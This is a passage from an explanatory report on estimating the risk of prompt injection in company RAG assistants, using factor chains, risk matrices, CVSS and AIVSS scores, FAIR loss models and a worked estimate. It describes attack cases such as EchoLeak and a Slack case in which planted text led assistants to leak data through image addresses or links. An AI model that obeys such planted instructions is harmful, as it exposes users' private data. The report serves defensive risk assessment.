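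Incident databases often depend on news reports. The OECD's entry on GeminiJack collects 11 articles published over three days in December 2025. Its machine-written labels class nine of them as reporting an incident and two as reporting only a hazard, although all 11 are about the same flaw and nobody had reported a victim. The explanation for one label is that harm "has occurred or was possible", a standard that would make almost any flaw an incident. A small firm that loses 200 customer records and tells only the customers may never appear in such a database.

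Vendors often add that they know of no exploitation. How much this is worth depends on whether anyone would have noticed. *Missing data as data*, an article on statistics, compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries with one where 10% report none and the rest say nothing. Burglary is probably rare in the first city, while the second could have plenty. For an assistant, let d be the probability that somebody notices and reports a given theft, and T the number of years of use. If nobody has reported a theft, the 95% upper bound on thefts a year is about

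3 / (d × T).

If people notice nine in ten thefts, a year with no noticed thefts rules out a rate above about three a year. If they notice one in a hundred, it rules out only rates above 300 a year. If the logs couldn't show a theft, the chance of noticing one is close to zero, and a year with none noticed is no evidence that thefts are rare.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when someone claims a drug caused no harm, reviewers ask how thorough the checks were, how many patients took it, and for how long. The same questions apply to a claim that an assistant has caused no harm. In EchoLeak, the stolen data was sent out in the address of an image that the browser loaded, so a log of the assistant's tool calls would have looked normal. To find the theft afterwards, an investigator would need the text of the answer, including the address,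 and preferably the retrieved passages. A firm that deletes its logs after 30 days can't check for an attack that a vendor discloses five months after learning of the flaw.

The firm can measure d by staging thefts of made-up records and counting how many are noticed. If staff or alarms catch 12 of 20, d is about 0.6, and a year with no detected thefts gives an upper bound of five thefts a year. That bound is so loose that one small firm will never settle the question from its own history, even with careful logging. A vendor with 1,000 similar customers and the same detection rate could lower the bound to 0.005 thefts per customer per year. Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak could therefore be very strong evidence, but an outsider can't estimate d without knowing how Microsoft looked for attacks.

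Selection bias mainly distorts estimates of A. A disclosed attack is still good evidence about E because it shows that a route exists.

### The application keeps changing

Evidence about an assistant goes out of date when the firm or its vendor changes the model. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attack emails from their contest on models that had not taken part. GPT-4o followed 58% of them, GPT-5 mini 47%, and GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting 22.8%. The rate also depends on the application around the model. When they moved the same attacks from an email assistant to a coding agent, with different instructions and context, GPT-4o's rate fell from 58% to 37%.

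Attackers also change their methods, so a filter's measured detection rate can be out of date within months. The contest's second phase began in March 2025, just over five weeks after the first ended, with stronger defences and a rule against reusing old attacks. The original text classifier detected 60% of the working attacks from the first phase and 42% of those from the second. The language-model judge missed 0.6% of the earlier attacks and 3.5% of the later ones. However, all three versions of the detector that reads a model's activations caught a larger share of the later attacks than of the earlier ones.

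No attack in the second phase got past all the defences combined when the assistant was GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had made six changes to the defences since the first phase, and they say they can't tell how much each one contributed. A firm that upgrades its model, filter and instructions in the same week won't be able to tell how much each upgrade changed its risk either.

It helps to decide in advance which events make an estimate out of date. Because the chain keeps the factors separate, most changes require new evidence on only one or two of them.

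| Event | Factors to estimate again |
|---|---|
| The model, its settings or the developer's instructions change | F, and R if the model rewords questions before searching |
| The firm indexes a new source, or outsiders gain a way to write to an old one | A and R |
| The embedding model, chunk size, reranker or number of passages changes | R |
| The assistant gets a new tool or connector, or wider permissions | E and L |
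| Outsiders gain access to a place where the assistant writes | E |
| Somebody publishes an attack on the same product or model | A, F and E |
| A filter or log reveals a real attempt | A |

New documents arrive every day, so the firm can't do a review for each one. It might rerun its marker documents every quarter, or whenever the index has grown by a fifth. Vendors may also update a hosted model with little notice. Running a small, fixed set of attacks every week should reveal large changes in the model's behaviour, but will miss small ones.

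Running the same test cases on the old and new versions gives a more precise comparison than using different cases for each, as Miller explains, because some cases are easy or hard for both versions. If the two sets of results are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with different cases. A fixed set goes out of date, so new attacks have to be added regularly. A firm without time for any of this should at least put an expiry date on its estimate.

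### Assessors disagree

When there are no data, risk analysts usually ask experts. The experts need to be well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the ranges they are 90% sure of should contain the true value. There seems to be no published study comparing people's estimates of injection risk in RAG applications with what later happened. The closest studies are about other kinds of AI risk.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) scored eight prompt injection attacks with a rating method from OWASP, and the results ranged from medium to critical. This is limited evidence that raters disagree, because the range may reflect differences between the attacks, and the raters were three language models rather than people.

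*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of human judgement. It covers criminals who use AI to attack companies, for example with ransomware, rather than attacks on AI applications, but it uses a similar chain of quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the loss. The researchers approached 43 security experts, nine of whom took part in a Delphi exercise, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

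They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the loss, than about probabilities. If this carries over to RAG, assessors will disagree most about A and L. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may arise only because a probability can't exceed one, which limits how far apart estimates can be. A large disagreement can also look small when the probabilities are low. Estimates of 0.1% and 5% for F look close on a scale from 0 to 100%, but the higher estimate leads to fifty times as many harmful events.

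The experts also differed in how well they allowed for being wrong. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' ought to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of that expert's range, which varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave an estimate a third of the baseline figure supplied for comparison, which suggests that not everyone used the information they were given. Even experts who agree may be wrong, and the researchers note that all nine could be far from the true value.

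According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), an expert's range covers uncertainty about a factor within the model but not the chance that the model leaves something out, such as an exit nobody has noticed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, much-discussed failure. For example, an assessor who has just read about EchoLeak may overestimate the probability of data theft and forget about wrong pressure settings.

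Replacing the experts with language models would make the estimates cheaper, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate panels of models. Murray and colleagues also tested such a panel. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These comparisons measure agreement with people rather than accuracy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes calibration against real outcomes as unresolved and notes that the human baseline is also uncertain, because groups of experts diverge.

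Disagreement is easier to handle when assessors give a number for each factor. Suppose one assessor at the heating firm expects 0.02 thefts a year and another expects 0.5. If they compare factors, they may find that both put R at 0.5, F at 0.1 and E at 0.4, but that one expects one campaign a year and the other expects 25. They can then check the mail filter's logs. Murray and colleagues defend publishing uncertain numbers on these grounds, since experts can't tell from a verbal rating exactly where they disagree.

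The firm can also check its assessors on questions it can answer soon. Before the marker test, each assessor could estimate how many of the 40 markers the search will retrieve and give a 90% range. Before the model test, they could do the same for the number of attacks that work. Assessors who do well on these questions may still be bad at guessing how many criminals will write next year. But an assessor whose ranges miss the answer half the time should widen their other ranges too.

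### Deciding with what there is

People who work on this problem tend to take one of three positions, and each suits some decisions better than others.

David C is the clearest example of someone who would concentrate on limiting the harm and assume that the model will obey an injected instruction. In the chain, this means setting F to 1 and working on E and L. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes Paté-Cornell's 1996 five-level ladder for treating uncertainty. This approach is on the bottom level, where the analyst identifies the worst case. At the top, the analyst draws a family of curves showing the probability of each degree of harm and how confident anyone can be in that probability. The bottom level needs no data about attackers, so small tests, missing incidents and disagreement among experts don't affect it.

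Assuming that every attack succeeds is the right way to decide what an assistant may do, as with the worst-case rule for tools, but it doesn't help with decisions that depend on likelihood. Under that assumption, a filter or a more robust model has no value, and the firm has no security reason to prefer Claude Opus 5 to a small model from 2024. The firm also can't use it to rank prompt injection against ransomware or a warehouse fire, which have bad worst cases too.

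For those decisions the firm needs a probability, and a range will often do. Suppose the assessors agree that thefts through the assistant will happen between 0.01 and 0.5 times a year, and that each would cost about £40,000. The expected loss is between £400 and £20,000 a year. A control that halves the risk for £100 a year is worth buying even at the bottom of the range, and one that costs £15,000 isn't worth buying even at the top. For a £3,000 filter that halves the risk, the break-even point is 0.15 thefts a year, so the firm knows what it has to find out. (A firm that one such loss would ruin should be willing to pay more.)

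Ranges can mislead because people forget how they were produced. Someone may copy the midpoint into a spreadsheet, and a year later it will look like a measurement. Murray and colleagues, who have worked on such estimates more than almost anyone, advise against using their exact figures for decisions at present. The range itself may also be too narrow, especially if it came from people who had all read the same reports. It is least reliable when used to claim that the risk is below some very small threshold, such as one theft in 10,000 years, because tests and records could not come close to confirming such a low rate.

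The most relaxed view is that the present risk is modest because the attacks observed so far are crude. Some evidence supports this. Google found few serious attempts on the public web, Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 injections aimed at stealing data, and in the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, fewer than one email in a hundred got through every stage, even though participants received feedback. An attacker who wants money from a heating firm can also send an ordinary fake invoice, which requires no knowledge of the firm's assistant.

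The observations come from publicly accessible places, though, and they describe the past. David C recalls that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. He fears a similar wave of breaches as firms build language models into most of their applications. Effective attacks are also becoming easier to produce. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a list of techniques that had worked in the contest. Without refinement, 90 of them worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2.

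Because current attacks are crude, the firm could reasonably try something it can quickly reverse, such as running the mailbox assistant for three months with no way to send anything out, while keeping full logs and counting attempted attacks. But their crudeness is a poor reason to connect the assistant to the payment system, since attackers may improve long before anyone at the firm reviews that decision.

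## Rating scales, severity scores and loss estimates

The heating firm could record the risk to its mailbox assistant in its register as a likelihood of 5 out of 5, a severity of 9.3 out of 10, or a loss of £4,000 a year. A likelihood rank usually reflects whether an attack can work, a severity score describes a flaw in a product, and only the loss estimate reflects how often the firm expects to be harmed. The difference matters a lot for prompt injection because researchers can easily demonstrate attacks, but hardly anyone has counted real ones.

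### Likelihood by impact

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. The assessor ranks each risk on both, often from 1 to 5, and the cell where the two ranks meet determines the risk's priority. The ranks are ordinal, so a 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high.

In the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, the assessor scores eight likelihood factors, such as the attackers' motive and how easy the flaw is to exploit, from 0 to 9 and averages the scores. The assessor calculates a separate average for impact. An average below 3 is low, one from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and one of 6 or above is high. A matrix then combines the two labels into one, so that high likelihood and medium impact give "high".

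Averaging is a poor way to score prompt injection risk because every stage of an attack has to succeed. If the firm removes every route the mailbox assistant could use to send data out, the probability of theft is zero. Under OWASP's method, the assessor might respond by cutting ease of exploitation from 9 to 1, which lowers the average of eight factors by only one point.

The choice of method also changes the ratings. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same set of threats to LLM systems with OWASP's method and with CVSS, the severity score used for software flaws. OWASP's ratings were higher in most cases, and six threats were critical under OWASP but none were under CVSS. The two methods use different factors. For example, OWASP's includes the attacker's motive, and CVSS includes whether a user must do something for the attack to succeed.

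### Feasible or frequent

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, set out the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, a method for organisations that deploy AI agents. It uses five-point scales, with likelihood running from "very rare" to "very likely". Their worked register covers an invented research assistant that searches the web:

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Reason given for the likelihood |
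|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through malicious websites | 4 | 5 | Real-world case studies have demonstrated it, and the attacker needs no access to the system |
| Lack of input sanitisation | 4 | 5 | Tools without it have proved susceptible to even simple injections |
| Insufficient model capability | 4 | 4 | Research has shown that weaker models make more errors and are easier to inject |
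| Made-up content | 4 | 5 | Studies have shown that models have a strong tendency to invent things |

The reasons given for the injection ratings are that an attack can work and costs little. These reasons are relevant to F, and a low cost may encourage more campaigns, but they don't indicate how many campaigns to expect or how often the assistant will open a poisoned page. Made-up content has the same likelihood rank as injection, although a research assistant may well invent something every week and the Common Crawl scan found injections on about eight pages in a million.

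A second worked example has the same problem. Khoo and colleagues rate the chance that a fictional coding tool deletes files or database tables at 4 out of 5 because similar tools have done it before, but they also describe such failures as "relatively rare and not easily reproduced".

Khoo and colleagues advise firms to reassess the risk after adding controls, but a rank based on demonstrations also can't come down. If an attack ranks 5 because somebody has shown it to work, it stays a 5 even after the firm replaces a small 2024 model with Claude Opus 5, because the old demonstration still exists.

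The framework uses these ranks to screen risks. The invented company adds controls for any risk with an impact of at least 3 and a likelihood of at least 4, which cuts 38 risks to ten. Feasibility is a sensible test for screening, because a firm needs basic protection even if nobody has counted the attacks. However, the framework applies the ranks inconsistently. The appendix rates the risk of missing records of the agent's decisions twice, with an impact of 1 in one place and 2 in another. The list of ten also omits the lack of input sanitisation, although the appendix marks it as relevant and rates it at 4 and 5.

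Other rating schemes use "likelihood" in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in which likelihood means how easily somebody could find and use a jailbreak. Prompt injection remains first in OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. That is a good reason to include it in the risk register, but an industry-wide ranking doesn't measure how often it happens at a particular firm.

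Matsuoka separates feasibility from frequency by grading the evidence. Level A is a controlled demonstration, B is an observation on a real system or released product, C is a confirmed incident in the wild, and D is a hypothesis. A plan assembled from steps that each have Level A evidence is still only a scenario, and Matsuoka doesn't use its feasibility to estimate how common it is. The firm could add an evidence column to its register. GeminiJack would get a B, and anyone reading "likelihood 5, evidence B" would know that the 5 wasn't based on a count of victims.

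### Why multiplying ranks misorders risks

Many registers multiply a likelihood rank by an impact rank, each from 1 to 5, to get a score out of 25. In an invented example, a firm defines its ranks in tenfold steps, so that likelihoods 1 to 5 mean about 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 events a year, and impacts 1 to 5 mean about £100, £1,000, £10,000, £100,000 and £1 million.

| Event | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Expected loss a year |
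|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false price leads to wrong orders | 3 | 3 | 9 | £10,000 |
| The assistant sends out a few customer records | 2 | 3 | 6 | £1,000 |
| The assistant sends out the whole customer list | 1 | 5 | 5 | £10,000 |

Losing the whole list comes last, although its expected loss is ten times that of the event above it and equal to that of the event at the top. The score is wrong because each rank here is a logarithm of the real quantity, and logarithms should be added. Adding the ranks gives 6, 5 and 6, which puts the events in the right order. Real scales seldom have such even steps, so adding ranks doesn't work in general. Even here, two risks in the same cell can differ a hundredfold in expected loss if each rank covers a tenfold range.

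Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that risk matrices can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. He found that they do worst, and can be worse than random ranking, when frequent events tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Prompt injection may well follow that pattern, since most injections found on the web are fairly mild and attempted thefts are rare.

### Ward and Harguess on RAG controls

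Ward and Harguess (2025), in *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, applied OWASP's factors to a generic RAG assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. They rated two risks before and after adding controls, and multiplied average likelihood by average impact:

| Risk | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 6.5 × 3 = 19.5, high | 4.63 × 2.25 = 10.41, low |
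| Poisoning of the RAG system | 6.63 × 3 = 19.88, high | 4.63 × 1.5 = 6.94, low |

OWASP's method produces a label, and the products of likelihood and impact don't always agree with the labels, so the top row doesn't show that the risk was cut nearly in half. A risk with 5.9 for both likelihood and impact would have a product of 34.8 and the label "medium", while the 19.5 here is labeled "high". The "high" label is also sensitive to small changes in impact. Both impacts were exactly 3, the lowest score that counts as medium impact, and at 2.9 both risks would have started with the label "medium".

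The improvement is itself a judgement, because Ward and Harguess changed the factor scores according to how they expected each control to limit an attacker. Adversarial training, for instance, is supposed to raise the skill an attacker needs from "some technical skills" to "security penetration skills". They call this stage validation, but it involved no attacks, and they leave red-team testing to future work. The assumption about skill looks doubtful because adaptive attacks tested by Nasr and colleagues broke trained defences almost every time, and AI coding assistants have since written such attacks themselves.

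The AI Security Pyramid of Pain can be used to set priorities, since it ranks controls by how much they force attackers to change their methods. Adversarial training and testing are at the top, followed by controls on data provenance, then input validation, with incident response at the bottom. It makes sense to rank provenance controls high because they can keep outsiders' text out of an answer altogether. Insiders also need attention because they already have access and can skip the first five steps of an outside attacker's plan.

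However, how much a control inconveniences the attacker is a poor measure of how much risk it removes. None of the paper's six groups of controls limits what the assistant can send out, perhaps because the assistant in its example only answers questions. A rule that blocks external images might remove the easiest way to get data out, at little cost to the firm, even if the attacker has to learn nothing new. The paper is useful as a checklist of controls, but before buying them in the order of the pyramid, a firm should work out which factor in its own chain each would lower, and by how much.

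### EchoLeak's two severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw in a product a base score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, four metrics describe how an attacker could exploit the flaw, three describe the damage, and one, called scope, records whether the damage reaches beyond the component with the flaw. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, which is critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, scored it 7.5, which is high. A public record of the flaw at GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, contains both sets of metrics:

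| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Scope | **Changed** | **Unchanged** |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | **Low** | **None** |
| Loss of availability | None | None |

They disagree on two metrics. Each score starts from an exploitability part, 3.9 in both cases, and an impact part, which is 4.7 for Microsoft and 3.6 for the NVD. When scope is unchanged, the formula adds the parts, and when it is changed, the formula also multiplies the sum by 1.08:

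NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5,

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3.

Changing only the scope in the NVD's metrics would give a score of 8.6, and changing only the integrity impact would give 8.2. Neither change is obviously wrong. The flaw was in Copilot, but the stolen data came from email and files, which an assessor could treat as part of the same Microsoft service or as separate from it. The planted text also altered Copilot's answer, which could count as a small loss of integrity.

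The same two sets of metrics appear on other Copilot information disclosure flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one flaw at 9.3 and its *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists another at 7.5, although Microsoft labels both "critical". NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) compares each of Microsoft's metrics with NIST's, so this kind of disagreement is routine enough for NIST to track.

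Both scorers rated EchoLeak as needing no user interaction, but the attack worked only after an employee asked a question that retrieved the email. Counting that question as interaction would lower the scores to 8.2 and 6.5. The newer CVSS version 4.0 has a separate value for passive interaction, which seems to fit better. It also replaces scope with separate impact ratings for the flawed system and for other systems.

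More importantly, a base score omits A, R and F. It doesn't depend on how many attackers there are, whether anyone's search would select their text, or how often the model follows the instructions in it. It also omits the value of the data to a particular firm. CVSS has optional metrics for a customer's own circumstances, but a published base score doesn't include them, so a 9.3 applies equally to a bank and to a firm whose Copilot can't reach any sensitive data.

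Static scoring can also miss an injection that has no conventional flaw behind it. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a test of add-on "skills" for AI agents, reports mean CVSS 4.0 scores of 3.57 for skills with prompt injection and 1.84 for those that expose data, both in the low band. It argues that CVSS can't represent a leak that happens because the agent follows an instruction. *SkillVetBench* proposes a language-model judge as the remedy, so it may overstate the gap. Still, the difference between EchoLeak's 9.3 and a mean of 3.57 suggests that "prompt injection" has no typical CVSS score.

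The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a separate number that estimates a probability, which STAR Labs describes as the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. For EchoLeak, it was 7.2% on 16 November 2026, nearly a year and a half after Microsoft announced that it had fixed the flaw for every customer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's entry in GCVE lists exploitation as "none", but that entry dates from three days after the flaw became public. EPSS covers activity against a flaw anywhere in the world, so 7.2% is not one firm's chance of losing data. An assistant that the heating firm built itself would normally have no CVE record and therefore no EPSS value.

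### OWASP's score for AI agents

*CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for rating AI risks, criticises CVSS for having no modifiers specific to AI. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is an attempt to supply them. It combines a CVSS 4.0 base score with ten factors that make an agent more dangerous, a multiplier for how mature the threat is, and another for the controls in place. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March, and Spektion, a security company, still described that version as current in mid-2026.

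*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a protocol for payments by AI agents, shows the arithmetic of the earlier version 0.5:

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agentic score) / 2 × threat multiplier × mitigation factor.

The study set the mitigation factor to 1. It set the threat multiplier to 0.97 because its attacks were demonstrations and nobody had seen them used against live systems. In one case, a base score of 8.9 became 6.3, which implies an agentic score of about 4.1. Averaging the two scores lowers the severity whenever the agentic score is below the base score. A simple RAG assistant has little autonomy, so a serious data leak could get a lower score from the specialised system than from plain CVSS.

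The 0.97 is the part of this formula closest to A, and it lowers the score by just 3%, so an attack seen only in a laboratory would rank barely below one that criminals use every day. OWASP's version 0.8 keeps a threat multiplier and includes a caveat about the difference between ordinal scales and scales with equal steps. The agentic factors may still help a firm compare its own assistants, since tools and access to data affect E and L, but the final score can't be used as a probability or a loss.

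### Losses in money

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), the general model behind the chain of factors, expresses risk as

annual loss = loss event frequency × loss magnitude.

Loss event frequency is A × R × F × E, and loss magnitude is L. The analyst first has to define what counts as an attack. If the analyst counts an attack only when planted text reaches the model, the attack frequency already includes R, and multiplying by R again would make the estimate too low.

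FAIR also divides L into primary losses, which the firm bears in dealing with the event, and secondary losses, which come from other people's reactions. Suppose a theft of customer records always costs £8,000 to investigate, and one theft in five also leads to £100,000 in claims and fines. The average L is £8,000 + 0.2 × £100,000 = £28,000, although each theft costs either £8,000 or £108,000.

Since nobody knows the factors exactly, the analyst gives each one a range. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of losses. This avoids assuming that all the worst cases happen together. Suppose each of four factors has a 90% range from a tenth of its middle value to ten times that value. Multiplying the extremes gives a range from a ten-thousandth of the middle value to ten thousand times it. If the errors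 are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is much narrower, from a hundredth to a hundred times the middle value, because 10 to the power √4 is 100.

The mean of that distribution is about 50 times its median, because a few very high draws pull it up. The gap is smaller for real probabilities, which can't exceed one. Two analysts with the same simulation could therefore report very different losses if one gives the median and the other gives the mean, which is the expected loss.

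Correct arithmetic doesn't make a loss estimate reliable when the data are missing. *CORTEX* lists FAIR among the established tools for measuring AI risk, but there seems to be no published FAIR analysis of prompt injection with an attack frequency based on counted attacks. The closest is Murray and colleagues' modelling of AI-assisted cybercrime, which uses expert estimates. The heating firm would also have to guess A and much of L.

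A rating of 5 and an estimate of two attack campaigns a year both rest on guesses, but people can check only the estimate against the mail filter's logs. A manager is less likely to mistake a loss estimate of £4,127 for an accounting figure if it is rounded to £4,000 and printed with its range.

### Which form for which decision

When deciding what to fix first, the firm can reasonably start by sorting flaws in the products it has bought by CVSS score, provided that somebody then checks for signs of exploitation and whether the flawed product can reach anything valuable. Only the vendor can fix a hosted service such as Copilot, so the firm has no say in the order of those repairs. For weaknesses in its own assistant, the firm can compare how much each repair would reduce A × R × F × E × L with what it would cost. This often needs less data than a full estimate. For example, if two repairs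 affect the same attacks, and one halves F while the other cuts E by 90%, the second removes more risk whatever the value of A.

**Approving a launch.** The people who approve a launch mainly need to know which harms are possible and whether the firm could survive them, so a feasibility rating is useful. A rating of "demonstrated, and no access needed" is a good reason to assume that the model will obey planted text and to insist on limits to what it can reach. Averaging or multiplying scores is dangerous because a low likelihood can hide an intolerable impact. A rule such as no launch while one planted email could make the application send out the whole customer list is safer than a rule that allows any score up to 12.

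Setting a budget for controls requires a loss estimate, because a control's price can't be compared with a drop in risk from "high" to "low". Even a wide range of estimated losses is sometimes enough to show whether a control is worth its price.

A firm deciding whether to buy insurance needs to know the chance of a very large loss more than the average loss. Suppose it has a 50% chance each year of a £2,000 loss and a 1% chance of a £1 million loss. The average is £11,000 a year. A policy that pays everything above the first £5,000 of a loss would not cover the smaller loss and would pay out £9,950 a year on average. At a premium of £15,000, the firm would lose money on it in most years, but may still want the policy if a £1 million loss would close it down. The firm should also check the wording, because a policy written for break-ins may not clearly cover an assistant that used its own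 permissions to email data out.

An insurer also faces the risk that many customers will have losses at once, which no single firm's estimate shows. Thousands of its customers may use the same assistant, and a flaw like EchoLeak affects all of them until the vendor fixes it. If a thousand firms each have a 1% yearly chance of a loss, and their losses are independent, they would produce about ten claims a year. If they all depend on one product, the same average could mean a thousand claims in one year out of a hundred and none in the other years.

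## A worked estimate for one deployment

Suppose a software company with revenue of about $40 million a year gives its support staff a RAG assistant. The company and the ranges used below are invented. Staff type a question, and the assistant searches the product manuals, the staff wiki and the tickets customers have submitted. It can also read customer records, but it has no tool for sending anything. Staff read its answer in a browser and write to the customer themselves, often pasting part of the answer into their reply.

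Anyone can open a ticket, so an outsider can put text into the corpus at almost no cost. The company is choosing between two versions of the assistant, which are otherwise identical. Version 1 displays images and links from external websites in its answers, and version 2 doesn't. The event to estimate is:

> Within the next twelve months, an outsider submits a support ticket containing planted instructions, the assistant follows them, and at least one customer record reaches someone outside the company as a result.

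This covers thefts that nobody notices, and leaves out false answers, dishonest employees and text planted in the wiki.

### The assumed ranges

The number of events a year is A × R × F × E, and multiplying this by L gives the annual loss. Every entry in the second column of this table is an assumption. A 90% range means the assessor sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

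| Factor | Assumed 90% range | Evidence that would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| A, campaigns a year | 0.5 to 20 | A search of past tickets for planted text, and a filter log with a measured catch rate |
| R, retrieved at least once | 0.05 to 0.8 | Marker tickets in a copy of the index, tested against a year of real questions |
| F, followed at least once | 0.02 to 0.3 | Attack texts by several writers, each run many times on the deployed model |
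| E, harm completed, version 1 | Fixed at 0.5 | A script that always obeys, connected to version 1's display |
| E, harm completed, version 2 | Fixed at 0.02 | The same script on version 2, and a check on what staff paste into replies |
| L, loss per event | $20,000 to $2 million | A count of the records one session can open, and studies of past breaches |

The range for R assumes that old tickets compete with manuals and wiki pages for a place in the context. If the assistant automatically summarised every new ticket, R would be close to 1.

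The top of the range for F is far below the success rates that adaptive attackers have achieved in tests, on the assumption that most people who send a ticket get no feedback from the assistant and haven't practised on a copy. F also depends on what the attacker asks for in the planted text. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tried to make models email out a user's details during banking tasks. For most models, asking for a password together with another sensitive detail, such as an address, worked better than asking for the password alone. The company should therefore test requests for several combinations of fields in its own records.

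The value for version 1 is 0.5 because its routes for leaking data have worked before. EchoLeak sent data out in an image's address, and *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists a 2024 case in which a message planted in a public Slack channel made Slack's AI leak data from private channels through a link. The attack can still fail if the model garbles the address or the browser blocks it. Version 2 closes both routes, and its value of 0.02 is a guess at the remaining risk.

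### From ranges to a distribution

A lognormal distribution is one in which the logarithm of a quantity follows the usual bell curve. It suits a quantity that could as easily be ten times too high as ten times too low. For a 90% range from low to high,

median m = √(low × high),

σ = ln(high / low) / 3.29,

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve. The median of A is √(0.5 × 20) = 3.16, and its σ is ln(40) / 3.29 = 1.12. The medians of R, F and L are 0.2, 0.077 and $200,000, with σ equal to 0.84, 0.82 and 1.40.

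*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, covers Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws used in FAIR analyses. For each factor, the computer draws a random number Z from a standard bell curve and converts it to a value with m × exp(σZ). Suppose it draws 1 for A, −0.5 for R, 0.3 for F and −1 for L. These draws give 9.7 campaigns a year, a 13% chance of retrieval, a 10% chance that the model follows the text, and a loss of $49,000. With these values, version 1 has 0.063 events a year and an average annual loss of about $3,100.

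With independent lognormal factors, a few lines of arithmetic give the same answer as many thousands of such draws. The medians multiply, and the squares of the σ values add. For version 1,

median = 3.16 × 0.2 × 0.077 × 0.5 ≈ 0.024 events a year,

σ² = 1.257 + 0.710 + 0.678 = 2.645, so σ = 1.63,

90% interval = median × exp(±1.645 × 1.63) ≈ 0.0017 to 0.36,

mean = median × exp(σ²/2) ≈ 0.092.

The same formula gives a mean of about $533,000 for L, so the expected loss is 0.092 × $533,000 ≈ $49,000 a year. Version 2 has the same inputs, except that E is 25 times smaller.

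| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median events a year | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| 90% interval | 0.0017 to 0.36 | 0.00007 to 0.014 |
| Mean events a year | 0.092 | 0.0037 |
| Chance of at least one event in a year | 7% | 0.4% |
| Expected loss a year | $49,000 | $2,000 |

The chance of at least one event is the average of 1 − exp(−λ) over the possible rates λ. For version 1, this chance is lower than the mean number of events because some draws imply several thefts in a year.

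The median for version 1 is one theft in about 41 years, but a few very bad draws pull the mean up to one in 11 years. Those draws affect the loss even more. The median loss is $4,900 a year, with a 90% interval from about $140 to $170,000, while the expected loss is $49,000, higher than the loss in 86% of the draws. The expected loss is the right number for a budget because it includes the draws that would hurt the company most, but it doesn't describe any single year. The company would lose nothing in about 93 years out of 100 and perhaps several hundred thousand dollars in any one of the others.

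R and F cannot exceed 1, but a lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so R exceeds 1 in about 3% of draws and F in about 0.1%. Capping both at 1 lowers version 1's mean from 0.092 to 0.088 events a year, and the expected losses to about $47,000 and $1,900. This correction is very small compared with the width of the interval.

The assumption that the factors are independent matters much more, because skilled attackers may send more tickets and also do better at every stage. In the extreme case, the factors all rise and fall together, and the ends of the interval come from multiplying the ends of the ranges:

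0.5 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.00025,

20 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.4.

If the factors are perfectly dependent, the interval runs from one theft in 4,000 years to more than two a year. The median stays at 0.024 thefts a year, but the mean rises from about 0.09 to about 0.6, even with R and F capped at 1. Perfect dependence is unlikely, but with a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair of factors, the interval is still about 0.0006 to 1 theft a year. An assessor who reports the result that assumes independence should say that its interval is probably too narrow and its mean probably too low.

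### Checking the loss range

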